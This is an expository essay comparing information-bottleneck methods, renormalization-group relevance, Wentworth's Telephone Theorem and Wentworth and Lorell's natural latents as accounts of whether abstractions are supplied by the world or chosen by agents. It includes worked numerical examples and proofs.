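Here λ₁ is a negative number that sets how fast the slowest mode fades, and f₁(t) depends only on the codeword. The correction from the second-slowest mode is smaller by a factor of about e^(−ΓΔt), where Γ is the gap between the two rates, so the formula becomes more accurate as Δt grows. For a system in equilibrium, the second mode adds no correction.

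Schmitt and colleagues also simulated a particle moving randomly in a landscape with two large valleys, each divided into two smaller ones. They fixed the number of values T could take and made β large. When the noise was weak, the particle rarely left its small valley, and a T with four values held about 2 bits of information about the future. When the noise was strong, the particle moved easily between neighbouring small valleys, so a T with two values, one for each large valley, held about 1 bit, and more values added little. The number of useful categories depended on the strength of the noise, which is a physical property of the system. The researchers chose how far ahead to predict, but they did not tell the algorithm about the valleys.

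### The distant surroundings as the target

The relevance variable can also be a region's distant surroundings. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) divides a physical system into three parts. The block is the region to summarise, X. The buffer surrounds the block and is left out of both variables. The environment is everything beyond the buffer, and it serves as Y. Leaving out the buffer keeps the summary from including details that affect only the block's immediate neighbours.

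They wanted to compare the bottleneck's notion of relevance with an older one from physics. The renormalization group is a family of techniques for finding how the description of a system changes at larger and larger scales. Most microscopic details stop mattering as the scale grows, but a few quantities continue to matter, and physicists call these "relevant". How quickly a quantity's correlations fade with distance depends on a number called its scaling dimension, Δ. The most relevant quantity (or "operator") has the lowest Δ.

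Gordon and colleagues consider a system on the surface of a long cylinder with circumference L, where the buffer is a section of length L_B. If the parts of the system interact only over short distances and the buffer is long, the probability of finding the block in configuration x, given an environment y, is approximately

p(x|y) = p(x)[1 + ε r(x) r(y)].

The number r(x) is the value of the most relevant operator on the edge of the block that faces the environment, and r(y) is its value on the facing edge of the environment. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so ε is the correlation between them. This correlation shrinks exponentially as the buffer gets longer. The effects of all other differences between block configurations shrink even faster, so the formula can leave them out.

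Substituting this into the bottleneck's self-consistent equations gives

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(β ε² r(x) ⟨r⟩ₜ),

where ⟨r⟩ₜ is the average of r over the configurations that share codeword t. The encoder depends on the block only through r(x). Two blocks that differ in thousands of microscopic details but have the same r(x) get the same codewords with the same probabilities.

T remains constant until β reaches a critical value,

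β_c ≈ 1/ε² ≈ exp(4πΔ₁L_B/L),

where Δ₁ is the scaling dimension of the most relevant operator and the second approximation holds for a wide cylinder. The coin and its unreliable witness follow the same rule. The correlation between them is 0.8, and 1/0.8² is the threshold of about 1.56 found earlier.

The standard test case in this field is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At its critical temperature, patches of aligned spins occur at every size. The most relevant operator is the magnetisation, the excess of up spins over down spins, and textbooks give its scaling dimension as 1/8. The energy, which depends on how many neighbours are aligned, is next, with a scaling dimension of 1. If the buffer is as long as the cylinder's circumference, the formula puts the threshold for magnetisation at about 4.8. A quantity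 whose correlation fades as fast as the energy's would have a threshold of about 287,000, and this difference comes from the physics of the grid.

Gordon and colleagues checked their prediction numerically on a cylinder only three spins around. They gave the bottleneck algorithm the probabilities of the configurations and allowed T two values. Below the predicted β_c, the value of T was random. Above it, T depended on the magnetisation of the block's edge, and the probabilities of T's values closely matched the theoretical curve. A test on such a small system checks the algebra but doesn't show that the method can handle difficult cases. Still, the algorithm found the right quantity without any information about which quantities physicists consider important.

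I(T;Y) and the scaling dimension come from separate theories, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the world supplies the relevance variable than the match between causal states and Salmon's classes is. Gordon and colleagues say the set-up is appealing because "the system itself defines relevance".

### Information at a distance and the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth proposed the same idea for abstraction in general. His essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* begins with someone who types "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the processor affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat other stars as points, because only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter at that distance.

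To make this precise, Wentworth takes a large collection of variables and specifies which ones count as near to each variable X. A summary f(X) is adequate if

p(far variables | X) = p(far variables | f(X)).

The coarsest adequate summary is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y, where Y is everything far away. The definition averages over the nearby variables. Someone planning the Los Angeles end of a drive from San Francisco needs to know which highway the driver will take and roughly when the car will arrive, but not which streets the driver will take to reach the highway. Wentworth also gives a version for planning, in which two interventions on X with the same summary must have the same effects far away.

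His Telephone Theorem is about why so little information travels far. It is named after the game in which players pass a whispered message down a line. The original message is M₀ and the later versions are M₁, M₂ and so on, where each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. In physics, the messages can be successive shells of air around a hot toaster. Influences travel through neighbouring places, so any effect of the toaster on a distant thermometer has to pass through every shell in between.

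*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact statement for a single step. For messages with finitely many possible values, two conditions are equivalent:

- The step loses no information about the original: I(Mₙ;M₀) = I(Mₙ₊₁;M₀).
- Some function fₙ(Mₙ) equals some function fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and each function keeps everything that its message reveals about M₀.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose M₂ holds as much information about M₀ as M₁ does. M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, so someone who knows M₁ learns nothing more about M₀ from M₂. Because the two amounts of information are equal, someone who knows M₂ also learns nothing more about M₀ from M₁. Any values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together must therefore give the same forecast, p(M₀|m₁) = p(M₀|m₂). The function f is this forecast, which one can compute from either message.

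Conversely, if the two functions always agree and each contains all of its message's information about M₀, then the two messages give the same forecast of M₀ and so contain the same amount of information about it.

The theorem is interesting when the chain is long. No step can increase the information about M₀, and the information can't fall below zero, so the loss per step must shrink towards zero. Any information about M₀ that survives in the long run must therefore be carried by quantities that are conserved from one message to the next, at least in the limit.

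Suppose the original message is two fair coin tosses, and each player repeats the first result perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. After one step, 0.531 bits of information about the second toss remain. About 0.008 bits remain after ten steps, and about 0.0001 after twenty. The full bit about the first toss remains throughout. A distant listener hears both results equally clearly, but the second gives almost no evidence about the original toss.

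The theorem treats M₀ as the variable to predict. For an abstraction of M₀ itself, M₀ is instead the source variable X and some distant Mₙ is the target Y. Mₙ₊₁ is a noisy copy of Mₙ, so by the refinement result, moving the target one step further away can merge groups of values of M₀ but never split them. If M₀ has finitely many values, the merging eventually stops, and every target beyond that point gives the same exact grouping.

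The exact grouping is not always a useful summary. If it were, this result would support the world-supplied view very strongly. In the example, the grouping keeps the second toss's two values separate at every finite distance, because the toss always carries some information, even if only a ten-thousandth of a bit. The bottleneck can drop the second toss only if β is finite.

In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner discuss two common misreadings of the theorem. The first is that it proves that distant parts of the world interact through low-dimensional summaries. They point out that Wentworth himself has sometimes cited it this way, but the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If a chain of computers copies a file without errors, the "summary" is the entire file. In slides for a talk hosted by the Topos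 Institute, Wentworth presents low dimensionality as an empirical finding about how one can divide up the world, which is easier to defend.

A quantity can carry information over a long distance without being exactly equal in neighbouring messages. The second misreading is that exact equality is required, and Wentworth has a counterexample. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a small independent error in each length, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. The average length in one generation almost never exactly equals the average in the next, but the errors in the averages shrink as the number of strings grows. Even after infinitely many generations, the average is as good as one direct measurement of the original.

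Chan, Lang and Jenner also doubt that the interesting abstractions are found at infinite distance. Schmitt and colleagues' work gives a reason for this doubt. Even with weak noise, a particle in one of two valleys will eventually hop to the other, so after an infinite time its starting point doesn't help predict where it is. If abstractions had to survive forever, "which valley" would not count as one. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of distance or time over which the amount of surviving information hardly changes. Information about the particle's exact position within a valley disappears quickly and information about which valley it is in disappears slowly, so in between there is a plateau at about one bit.

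### How distance narrows the choice

A small example shows how much the distance between source and target can matter. Let A and B be independent Gaussian quantities with mean zero and equal variance. The next value of each depends only on its present value and some noise. A changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive steps, while B changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.5. After k steps the correlations are 0.99ᵏ and 0.5ᵏ. The source variable X is the present pair (A, B), and the target Y is the pair k steps later.

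The bottleneck has an exact solution for Gaussian variables. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) uses this solution to compare the bottleneck with renormalization. T consists of noisy measurements of certain combinations of the source variables, and each combination enters T when β passes a threshold specific to it. Here the combinations are A and B, and the threshold for each is 1/ρ², where ρ is that variable's correlation with its own value k steps later.

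| Steps ahead | A enters at β = | B enters at β = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2.73 | about 10³⁰ |

When predicting one step ahead, an agent with β = 3 keeps only A, while an agent with β = 10 keeps both A and B. For any horizon from 2 to 54 steps, both agents keep only A. They still differ in precision, since at ten steps the first stores 1.58 bits about A and the second stores 2.67. But neither agent had to choose β or the horizon carefully to arrive at the same variable.

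Distance can also make different targets require nearly the same summary. Suppose one agent wants to predict the future value of A + B and another wants to predict A − B. The present values of these targets are uncorrelated, so summaries made for the present values would have nothing in common, like those of the engineers with their coins. The agents' best forecasts for one step ahead have a correlation of 0.59. For ten steps ahead the correlation is 0.999998, because the present value of B is by then practically useless to both agents and each forecast is little more than a multiple of A.

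This doesn't work for every target. If an agent cares only about B ten steps from now, A provides no information about that target, and the present value of B provides less than a millionth of a bit. This agent keeps nothing until β exceeds a million. Its summary therefore still doesn't match the others', even though the distance to the target leaves very little information on which they could differ.

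The example also depends on the large difference between the two correlations. If B had a one-step correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.5, the thresholds at 50 steps would be 2.73 and 7.54. The agent with β = 3 would keep only A, and the agent with β = 10 would keep both. Schmitt and colleagues note that climate, ecosystems and disordered materials often have many overlapping timescales. Their method can still find good predictors in such systems, but the results should depend more on the horizon and on β.

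### What someone still has to choose

A relativist will point out that researchers made choices in setting up all these problems. Gordon and colleagues chose the block, the width of the buffer and the definition of the environment. Schmitt and colleagues chose Δt. Wentworth writes that what counts as "nearby" may vary by application. Kline and Palmer note that the mathematics of the bottleneck does not itself favour long-distance modes unless someone chooses the joint distribution of X and Y so that it does. They consider this freedom useful, because a biologist could replace distance with biological function and use the same equations.

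People who study prediction in living things do choose the relevance variable. In *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) define it as a variable known to have functional importance for the system. For a cell that senses nutrients, they suggest it might be the future concentration or the future rate of change. Both lie in the future, so a rule to predict the future doesn't decide between them. In their main example, a mass on a spring, the target is both the position and the velocity at a later time, and the best encoding of the present depends on how far ahead that time is.

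Selecting only part of the distant environment can change the answer too, even in the Ising model. Suppose an observer's instruments can detect whether distant neighbouring spins are aligned, but not whether they point up or down. Flipping every spin in the environment reverses the sign of r(y) but leaves the instrument readings unchanged. Averaging over the original and flipped environments cancels the magnetisation term in p(x|y), and the leading term that remains comes from the energy. If β were large enough to make any summary worthwhile, this observer would summarise the block by its energy.

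Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". This seems to conflict with their remark that the system defines relevance, and a relativist could reasonably use the quoted statement against anyone who cites their result in support of natural abstractions.

I think there is a good reply to part of this.

The task in their paper is to describe how the block affects places far away from it. This task can be stated without any knowledge of magnetisation, yet the resulting summary is the magnetisation. Choosing a buffer therefore specifies much less about the summary than choosing a transcript or a speaker's identity as Y, which already names the feature the summary will contain. Choosing the buffer sets the scale, and the physics of the grid determines which feature matters at that scale.

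The two-process example also shows that the scale need not be exact. Both agents kept A at every horizon from 2 to 54 steps. When a system has a range of horizons like this, an arbitrary choice within it affects how precisely the agents keep the variable, but not which variable they keep.

There is also a reason to expect many agents to face roughly the same task. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise soon washes out the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, so the mouse could not use that information even if it had it. The cat's position and direction of movement have lasting effects and would matter for many goals besides escape. On this account, agents with different goals would need roughly the same information about the cat, as long as they are at some distance from it.

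A flea on the same cat is close enough that individual hairs matter a great deal to it. Similarly, a satellite in low orbit cannot treat the Earth as a point, because the bulge at the equator alters its path. These agents are inside the buffer, so they cannot work out what to keep from what survives at long range. The world-supplied view can accept this by saying that abstractions are natural at a particular scale. It then gives up the idea of one set of summaries for everybody, but unlike relativism, it still allows that two agents at the same scale can want different things and have reason to keep the same variable.

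The choice of block is harder to dismiss, because a buffer of any width has to surround something, and neither the future nor the distant environment determines whether the block should be a gear, half a gear, or a gear together with part of its axle. Each of these has a well-defined summary of the information relevant far away. In his slides, Wentworth makes the empirical claim that we can pick the chunks so that their summaries are low-dimensional, but this leaves open how to pick them. Natural latents face a related question about how to divide the data into observables, even though their definition has no relevance variable.

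## The view that redundancy across variables replaces the target

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define abstractions without a relevance variable. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same data but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains her concept, whatever hidden variables he uses.

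The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised an old reason to think she never can, which is that two theories can agree on every observation and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell reply that concepts seem to converge in practice. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must have mostly picked out the possible meanings before it heard the word. They also cite the success of merging separate neural networks. This evidence doesn't guarantee that two particular agents will share a concept, and they wanted conditions that do.

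### Mediation and redundancy

The data consist of two or more observables, X1, ..., Xn. An agent adds a latent variable Λ to its model to explain how the observables are related. Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions on Λ.

The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, the observables are independent:

p(x1, ..., xn | λ) = p(x1|λ) × ... × p(xn|λ).

This rarely holds exactly, so the definition allows an error of up to ε, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that the formula implies. With two observables, the condition becomes I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε, which means that X1 and X2 share at most ε bits of information once Λ is known.

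The second condition is redundancy. Each observable alone determines Λ, up to an error of ε bits:

H(Λ|Xj) ≤ ε for every j.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where X1 and X2 are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can measure it in one region and so learn something about the other. Once they know the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about the second region from the detailed state of the first, because chaotic collisions have scrambled everything else. The temperature therefore satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because either region contains enough molecules to determine it very precisely.

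Mediation sets a minimum on what a latent must contain and redundancy sets a maximum, so it is easy to satisfy one condition without the other. An earlier essay of theirs, also called *Natural Latents*, gives several examples. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant, since either region reveals it, but it doesn't mediate, because the regions still share an exact temperature that it doesn't specify. The temperature together with the roll of an unrelated die mediates, but it isn't redundant, because neither region reveals the roll. The complete state of one region also mediates, but the other region is far from sufficient to determine it.

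### Why every mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. The earlier essay compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. Any information that the two observables share must have passed through the pipe. Λ′ can be recovered in full from either observable, so it must also have passed through the pipe and can be read from the pipe's contents.

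For two observables, the exact version has a short proof. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, for some functions f1 and f2. Given a value λ of the mediator Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But they are also equal, and two quantities can be both equal and independent only if neither varies. Each λ therefore determines a single value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

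Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams, but with two observables a little algebra is enough. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when Λ is known splits into two parts:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ,X1) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ).

The first part is at most H(Λ′|X1), which is one redundancy error. The second is what X1 reveals about Λ′ when Λ is already known. This can't exceed I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X2), the mediation error plus the other redundancy error. So

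H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

They test this bound on a coin. Carol thinks its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, in effect the face that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches, and Λ is the bias, which mediates exactly because the flips are independent once it is known. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

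That figure is small because the two medians usually agree. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is about the precision 1,000 flips can give. This interval covers about 6% of the range, and within it the median carries roughly 1 bit.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that a bound of 0.058 bits is enough, which follows from the derivation above because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the general bound is nearly three times the true value here, but still useful.

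The bound grows, and so gets worse, as the number of observables increases. Grouping them usually helps. A single roll of a loaded die gives very little information about how the die is loaded, but if we treat 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each, either one gives a fair estimate.

### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it can take either role in the theorem. This gives three corollaries.

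Because a natural latent Λ is redundant, any other mediator must determine it. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information and perhaps more. In the gas, a full record of what happened between the two regions would mediate between them, so one could work out the temperature from it.

As the mediator, Λ determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest of them. For example, the temperature of a gas determines whether the gas is above 50°C and whether it is above 100°C.

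If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling, like temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. When the natural latent conditions hold only approximately, knowing one leaves a small, bounded uncertainty about the other.

The minimal sufficient statistic is unique in much the same way, but only once someone has chosen the relevance variable Y, whereas the uniqueness of a natural latent requires only the distribution of the observables.

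### When a natural latent exists

Uniqueness doesn't guarantee existence, and for many distributions there is no natural latent at all. In the exact case with two observables, redundancy requires functions with

f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1,

and mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent once this common value is known. Conversely, if some common value has this property, it is a natural latent. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

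Suppose two newspapers print last night's lottery number, and each also prints its own crossword. The lottery number is a natural latent over the two papers because either paper reveals it and, once we know it, nothing else in one paper helps us predict the other. If the papers also ran the same weather forecast, the natural latent would be the number and the forecast together.

A small amount of noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent, as in the example of the coin and its unreliable witness. Every combination of coin and report can occur, so a function of the coin and a function of the report always agree only if both are the same constant. A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits of shared information unexplained. A latent that copies the coin explains all of it, but the report then leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so neither latent is a good approximation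 to a natural latent.

Three observables can also share information that no two of them have in common. If the observables are A, B and A xor B, each pair is independent, so only a constant is redundant. But a constant doesn't mediate, because the three are not jointly independent.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, as with the gas. They also give the example of a system in which one part changes much more slowly than the other. Over a suitable period, the slow part almost certainly stays the same, while the fast part's state stops depending on where it started. The slow part is then an approximate natural latent between the system's initial and final states. The particle that moves freely within a valley but seldom leaves it should fit this description, with the valley as the latent.

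Whether an error counts as small depends on how much information the observables share. The earlier essay gives two flips of a coin with unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because two flips are too few to identify the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the flips share only 0.08 bits. A constant latent therefore has an error of only 0.08 bits, even though it captures none of the shared information.

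### What Alice can guarantee

To answer the question about Alice and Bob, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents give the same probabilities to the observables X1 and X2, and agree on how to divide the data into those two pieces. Whether this second agreement reintroduces a target is a separate question. They also assume that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2, since a model that left some of the relation between them unexplained would be unfinished. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

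One direction is the first corollary again. If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

For the other direction, Bob could use X1 as his latent. Given X1, X1 is constant and therefore independent of X2, so the mediation condition holds. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also have used X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent already mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

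In the newspaper example, suppose Alice's latent is the lottery number plus the first paper's crossword. This latent satisfies the mediation condition. But if Bob uses the second paper as his latent, nothing in his model determines that crossword, so Alice's latent can't be translated into his model.

The proof of the converse relies on strange Bobs, such as one who explains two newspapers by memorising one of them, which is hardly an abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell say that, "absent further constraints", only natural latents have the guarantee. If we knew that Bob had limited memory, for example, Alice might be able to translate other latents to him too. The first direction doesn't have this weakness, because a natural latent translates to every Bob whose latent mediates between the variables.

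Redundancy is enough to make a latent safe to translate, because by the central theorem any redundant latent, even one that doesn't mediate, is a function of Bob's latent. For example, Alice could translate the last digit of the lottery number as safely as the whole number. If her latent also mediates, it includes everything that is safe to translate.

A latent that is a function of Bob's latent is shared only in a fairly weak sense. If Bob memorises the first newspaper, his memory includes the lottery number, but he need not have a separate concept of it. A reviewer of the earlier *Natural Latents* makes the similar point that agents with a lot of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete classification of types of tree. The classification keeps the information in the old concept, which is fine for communication, but someone inspecting the model might struggle to find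 it.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect agents to represent natural latents more directly. A system that has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel will tend to send the smallest mediator, and a system that has to reason reliably when some of its inputs fail will tend to track the largest redundant latent. They offer both as intuitions, without proof. The convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on something like these arguments, because the theorem covers what one can compute from Bob's latent, not which variables Bob will represent.

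### What has taken the place of Y

The definition of a natural latent treats all observables alike, unlike the bottleneck, which treats X and Y differently. Swapping X1 and X2 leaves the definition unchanged, and each variable limits what we may keep from the other. If X1 and X2 are two newspapers, a crossword in the first is noise because the second doesn't contain it, so nobody has to declare crosswords irrelevant.

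Alice's guarantee holds for any Bob whose latent mediates between the same observables. She doesn't need to know what he wants or how he models the data. A bottleneck solution, by contrast, is best for a particular Y.

That is a large class of latents, but not every agent's model contains one. If Bob has no interest in how X1 relates to X2, his model may contain no mediator, and the theorem then doesn't apply to him. The natural latent also omits information that only one observable holds, even if an agent wants it. If the three engineers' independent coins are the observables, the natural latent is a constant, because the coins have nothing in common. This doesn't help an engineer who wants to know A, though it is a fair description of what the three engineers could expect to share.

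Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to science. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory explains all the interactions between them with new hidden variables. Any natural latent over those parts is then a function of the new variables, whatever they are. In principle, scientists could use this to check which of their concepts will survive the next theory, much as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

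### Latents that the data only estimate

The bias of Carol's coin fails the strict redundancy condition above because it has infinitely many digits, and no finite batch of flips determines them all. Getting a latent that the batches do determine requires rounding. The next table compares four latents that one could compute from Carol's first batch. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once the second batch is known. The two batches share about 3.88 bits in total.

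| Latent computed from the first batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 3.88 |
| The median | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| The frequency of heads, sorted into ten equal bins | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| The exact number of heads | 6.09 | 0 |

Finer bins explain more of what the batches share but are harder to recover from the second batch. The ten bins are a reasonable compromise, though an error of a full bit is probably not negligible.

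The earlier essay used a weaker condition, which avoids rounding. It doesn't require X1 to determine Λ, only that X1 and X2 give the same information about it. Once we know one observable, the other should add almost nothing:

I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and this condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that satisfies the original, stricter condition a deterministic natural latent. The coin's bias fits the stochastic definition better. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy errors are about half a bit each, because a second batch of equal size narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2. Larger batches don't reduce this error, but they increase the information the batches share, which is nearly 9 bits with a million flips in each.

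The unknown bias works as a latent because its low-order digits are uncertain. Replacing it with the frequency of heads in all 2,000 flips ruins the latent, because anyone who knows that frequency and the first batch can subtract to find the exact number of heads in the second. The batches are then far from independent given the overall frequency, and each adds a great deal to what the other reveals about that frequency. The earlier essay describes the same mistake for a loaded die, and notes that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from it.

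The weaker condition also makes the guarantee weaker, because stochastic natural latents are unique only up to irrelevant noise. For example, the bias of a coin is a stochastic natural latent over its flips. So is the pair consisting of the bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on some day in 2033, because the flips give no information about the rainfall. If Alice used this pair and Bob used only the bias, his latent would not determine hers. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could therefore guarantee only that, once we know Bob's latent, Alice's tells us nothing more about the observables. In the September version, they use the stricter condition and show that her latent is a function of his.

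### Whether the weaker form implies the stricter one

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones have the better guarantee, so it would be convenient if the existence of a stochastic one always implied the existence of a deterministic one. In the exact case it does, because one can remove the noise and keep the value of the deterministic constraint. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with comparably small errors, and they offered a bounty for a proof.

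In August 2025 they announced a proof of their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step was invalid, and nobody could repair it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the error of that step grows without limit. These refuted the proof but not the conjecture, which numerical searches continued to support. The essay suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

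In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that he had produced over about a month with the help of large language models. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that, for two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The total error is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, and C is the same for every distribution.

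Someone else had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI, and Lorell's proof, with small adjustments, proves that version too. This makes it unlikely that the computer verified a subtly different claim. The conjecture now looks settled for two observables, in the sense that a finite C exists. Other contributors have posted machine-checked extensions to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

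The size of C is less satisfactory. Lorell's first value was 1,771. Contributors reduced it to 698 and then 96 within weeks, while numerical experiments suggest the true value is close to 2. For Carol's coin, the stochastic errors of the bias add up to about 1 bit, so even C = 96 guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 96 bits. This guarantee doesn't help, since a constant latent already has a total error of 3.88 bits. The ten bins have a total error of 1.44 bits, which is consistent with a true value near 2.

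Lorell has not written the proof out in prose, and he hopes for a simpler one that shows how to construct the deterministic latent. For now, the proven bound is informative only when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with what the observables share. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this proof or its bound, because Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for deterministic latents.

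## When the bottleneck and natural latents give the same answer

The bottleneck method requires a relevance variable, unlike natural latents, but for some data the two select the same summary. Suppose a third newspaper, with its own crossword, prints the same lottery number as the two in the earlier example. The number is then the natural latent over all three papers. Compressing the first paper with either the second or the third as the relevance variable also yields the lottery number.

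### Any other observable will do as the target

Let Λ be an exact natural latent over X1, ..., Xn. Take one observable Xi as the source variable and any other observable Xj as the target. By mediation, Xi and Xj are independent once Λ is known. T is computed from Xi alone, so T and Xj are also independent once Λ is known, and I(T;Xj|Λ) = 0. By redundancy, Λ is a function of Xj, so adding Λ to Xj adds no information. Therefore

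I(T;Xj) = I(T;Xj,Λ) = I(T;Λ) + I(T;Xj|Λ) = I(T;Λ).

The bottleneck objective becomes I(Xi;T) − βI(T;Λ), which doesn't include Xj. Λ is also a function of Xi, so by Kolchinsky and colleagues' result for targets that are functions of the source, T = Λ is optimal for every β above 1, and a constant is optimal for β below 1. Any other optimal T for β above 1 contains the same information as Λ, perhaps with irrelevant noise.

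The same argument works if the target is all the other observables together. Two people who compress different papers, with different targets and different values of β above 1, will therefore both keep only the lottery number.

This holds only for targets in the set. If the target is the first paper's crossword, the best summary of that paper is the crossword. If the target is the second paper's crossword, the best summary is constant, because the first paper contains no information about it. If the target is the first paper itself, the best summary keeps the whole paper. The agreement therefore doesn't refute the relativist, who can always choose a target outside the set or a private detail within it.

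### The bottleneck as a search for natural latents

The two methods are also related when there is no exact natural latent. Take two observables, with X1 as the source and X2 as the target. For any T computed from X1, the mediation error is

I(X1;X2|T) = I(X1;X2) − I(T;X2).

The weaker redundancy condition, which defines stochastic natural latents, has two errors. One of them, I(T;X2|X1), is zero because T depends on X1 alone. The other is

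I(T;X1|X2) = I(T;X1) − I(T;X2).

Substituting these into the bottleneck objective gives

I(X1;T) − βI(T;X2) = redundancy error + (β − 1) × mediation error − (β − 1)I(X1;X2).

The last term doesn't depend on T, so for β above 1, optimizing the bottleneck objective means searching for an approximate natural latent, though only among summaries of X1. The trade-off parameter β sets the relative weight of the two errors, which count equally at β = 2.

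*Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) gave a similar interpretation long before anyone defined natural latents. It showed that the ordinary bottleneck compresses one variable while bringing the joint distribution as close as possible to one that satisfies the mediation condition, meaning that the two variables are independent given T.

The formula also gives a converse to the agreement result. If a single T is optimal for every β above 1, then T is an exact natural latent, apart from irrelevant noise. As β grows without limit, any mediation error would eventually make the weighted sum of the two errors larger than it would be if T kept all of X1, so the mediation error must be zero. As β falls towards 1, the weighted sum for a constant T shrinks to zero, so the redundancy error of the optimal T must also be zero. With two observables, the same T is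 therefore optimal for every β above 1 if and only if an exact natural latent exists, although that latent may be a constant.

If Λ has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red in the strict sense, then I(T;Xj) differs from I(T;Λ) by at most the larger of these errors. Switching the target from X2 to X3 therefore changes the bottleneck score of any T by at most β(ε_med + ε_red). When the errors are small and β is moderate, a summary that is best for one target is nearly best for the other. This guarantee is useless at very large β, because the bottleneck will use many bits to keep a tiny amount of information that only one target shares with the source.

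### A bit and its flipped copy

The two methods give different answers for a coin X1 and an unreliable witness's report X2, which differs from X1 with probability 0.1. X1 and X2 have 0.531 bits of mutual information.

With X2 as the target, the best summary of X1 is a constant up to β ≈ 1.56. Above that it is a noisy copy of X1, which is wrong 5.4% of the time at β = 2 and approaches X1 as β grows. The bottleneck gives a definite answer at every β, but a user can't tell from that answer alone that it isn't a natural latent. The user can find signs of this by varying β or exchanging source and target. If X2 is compressed with X1 as the target, the summary approaches X2 instead of X1 as β grows, and the two differ 10% of the time.

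Neither X1 nor a constant is a good natural latent for this pair, and no other function of the two bits does better. A latent computed from the pair without adding noise corresponds to one of the 15 ways to group the four possible outcomes. Of these 15 latents, X1 alone and X2 alone have the smallest total of the mediation error and the two strict redundancy errors, at 0.469 bits.

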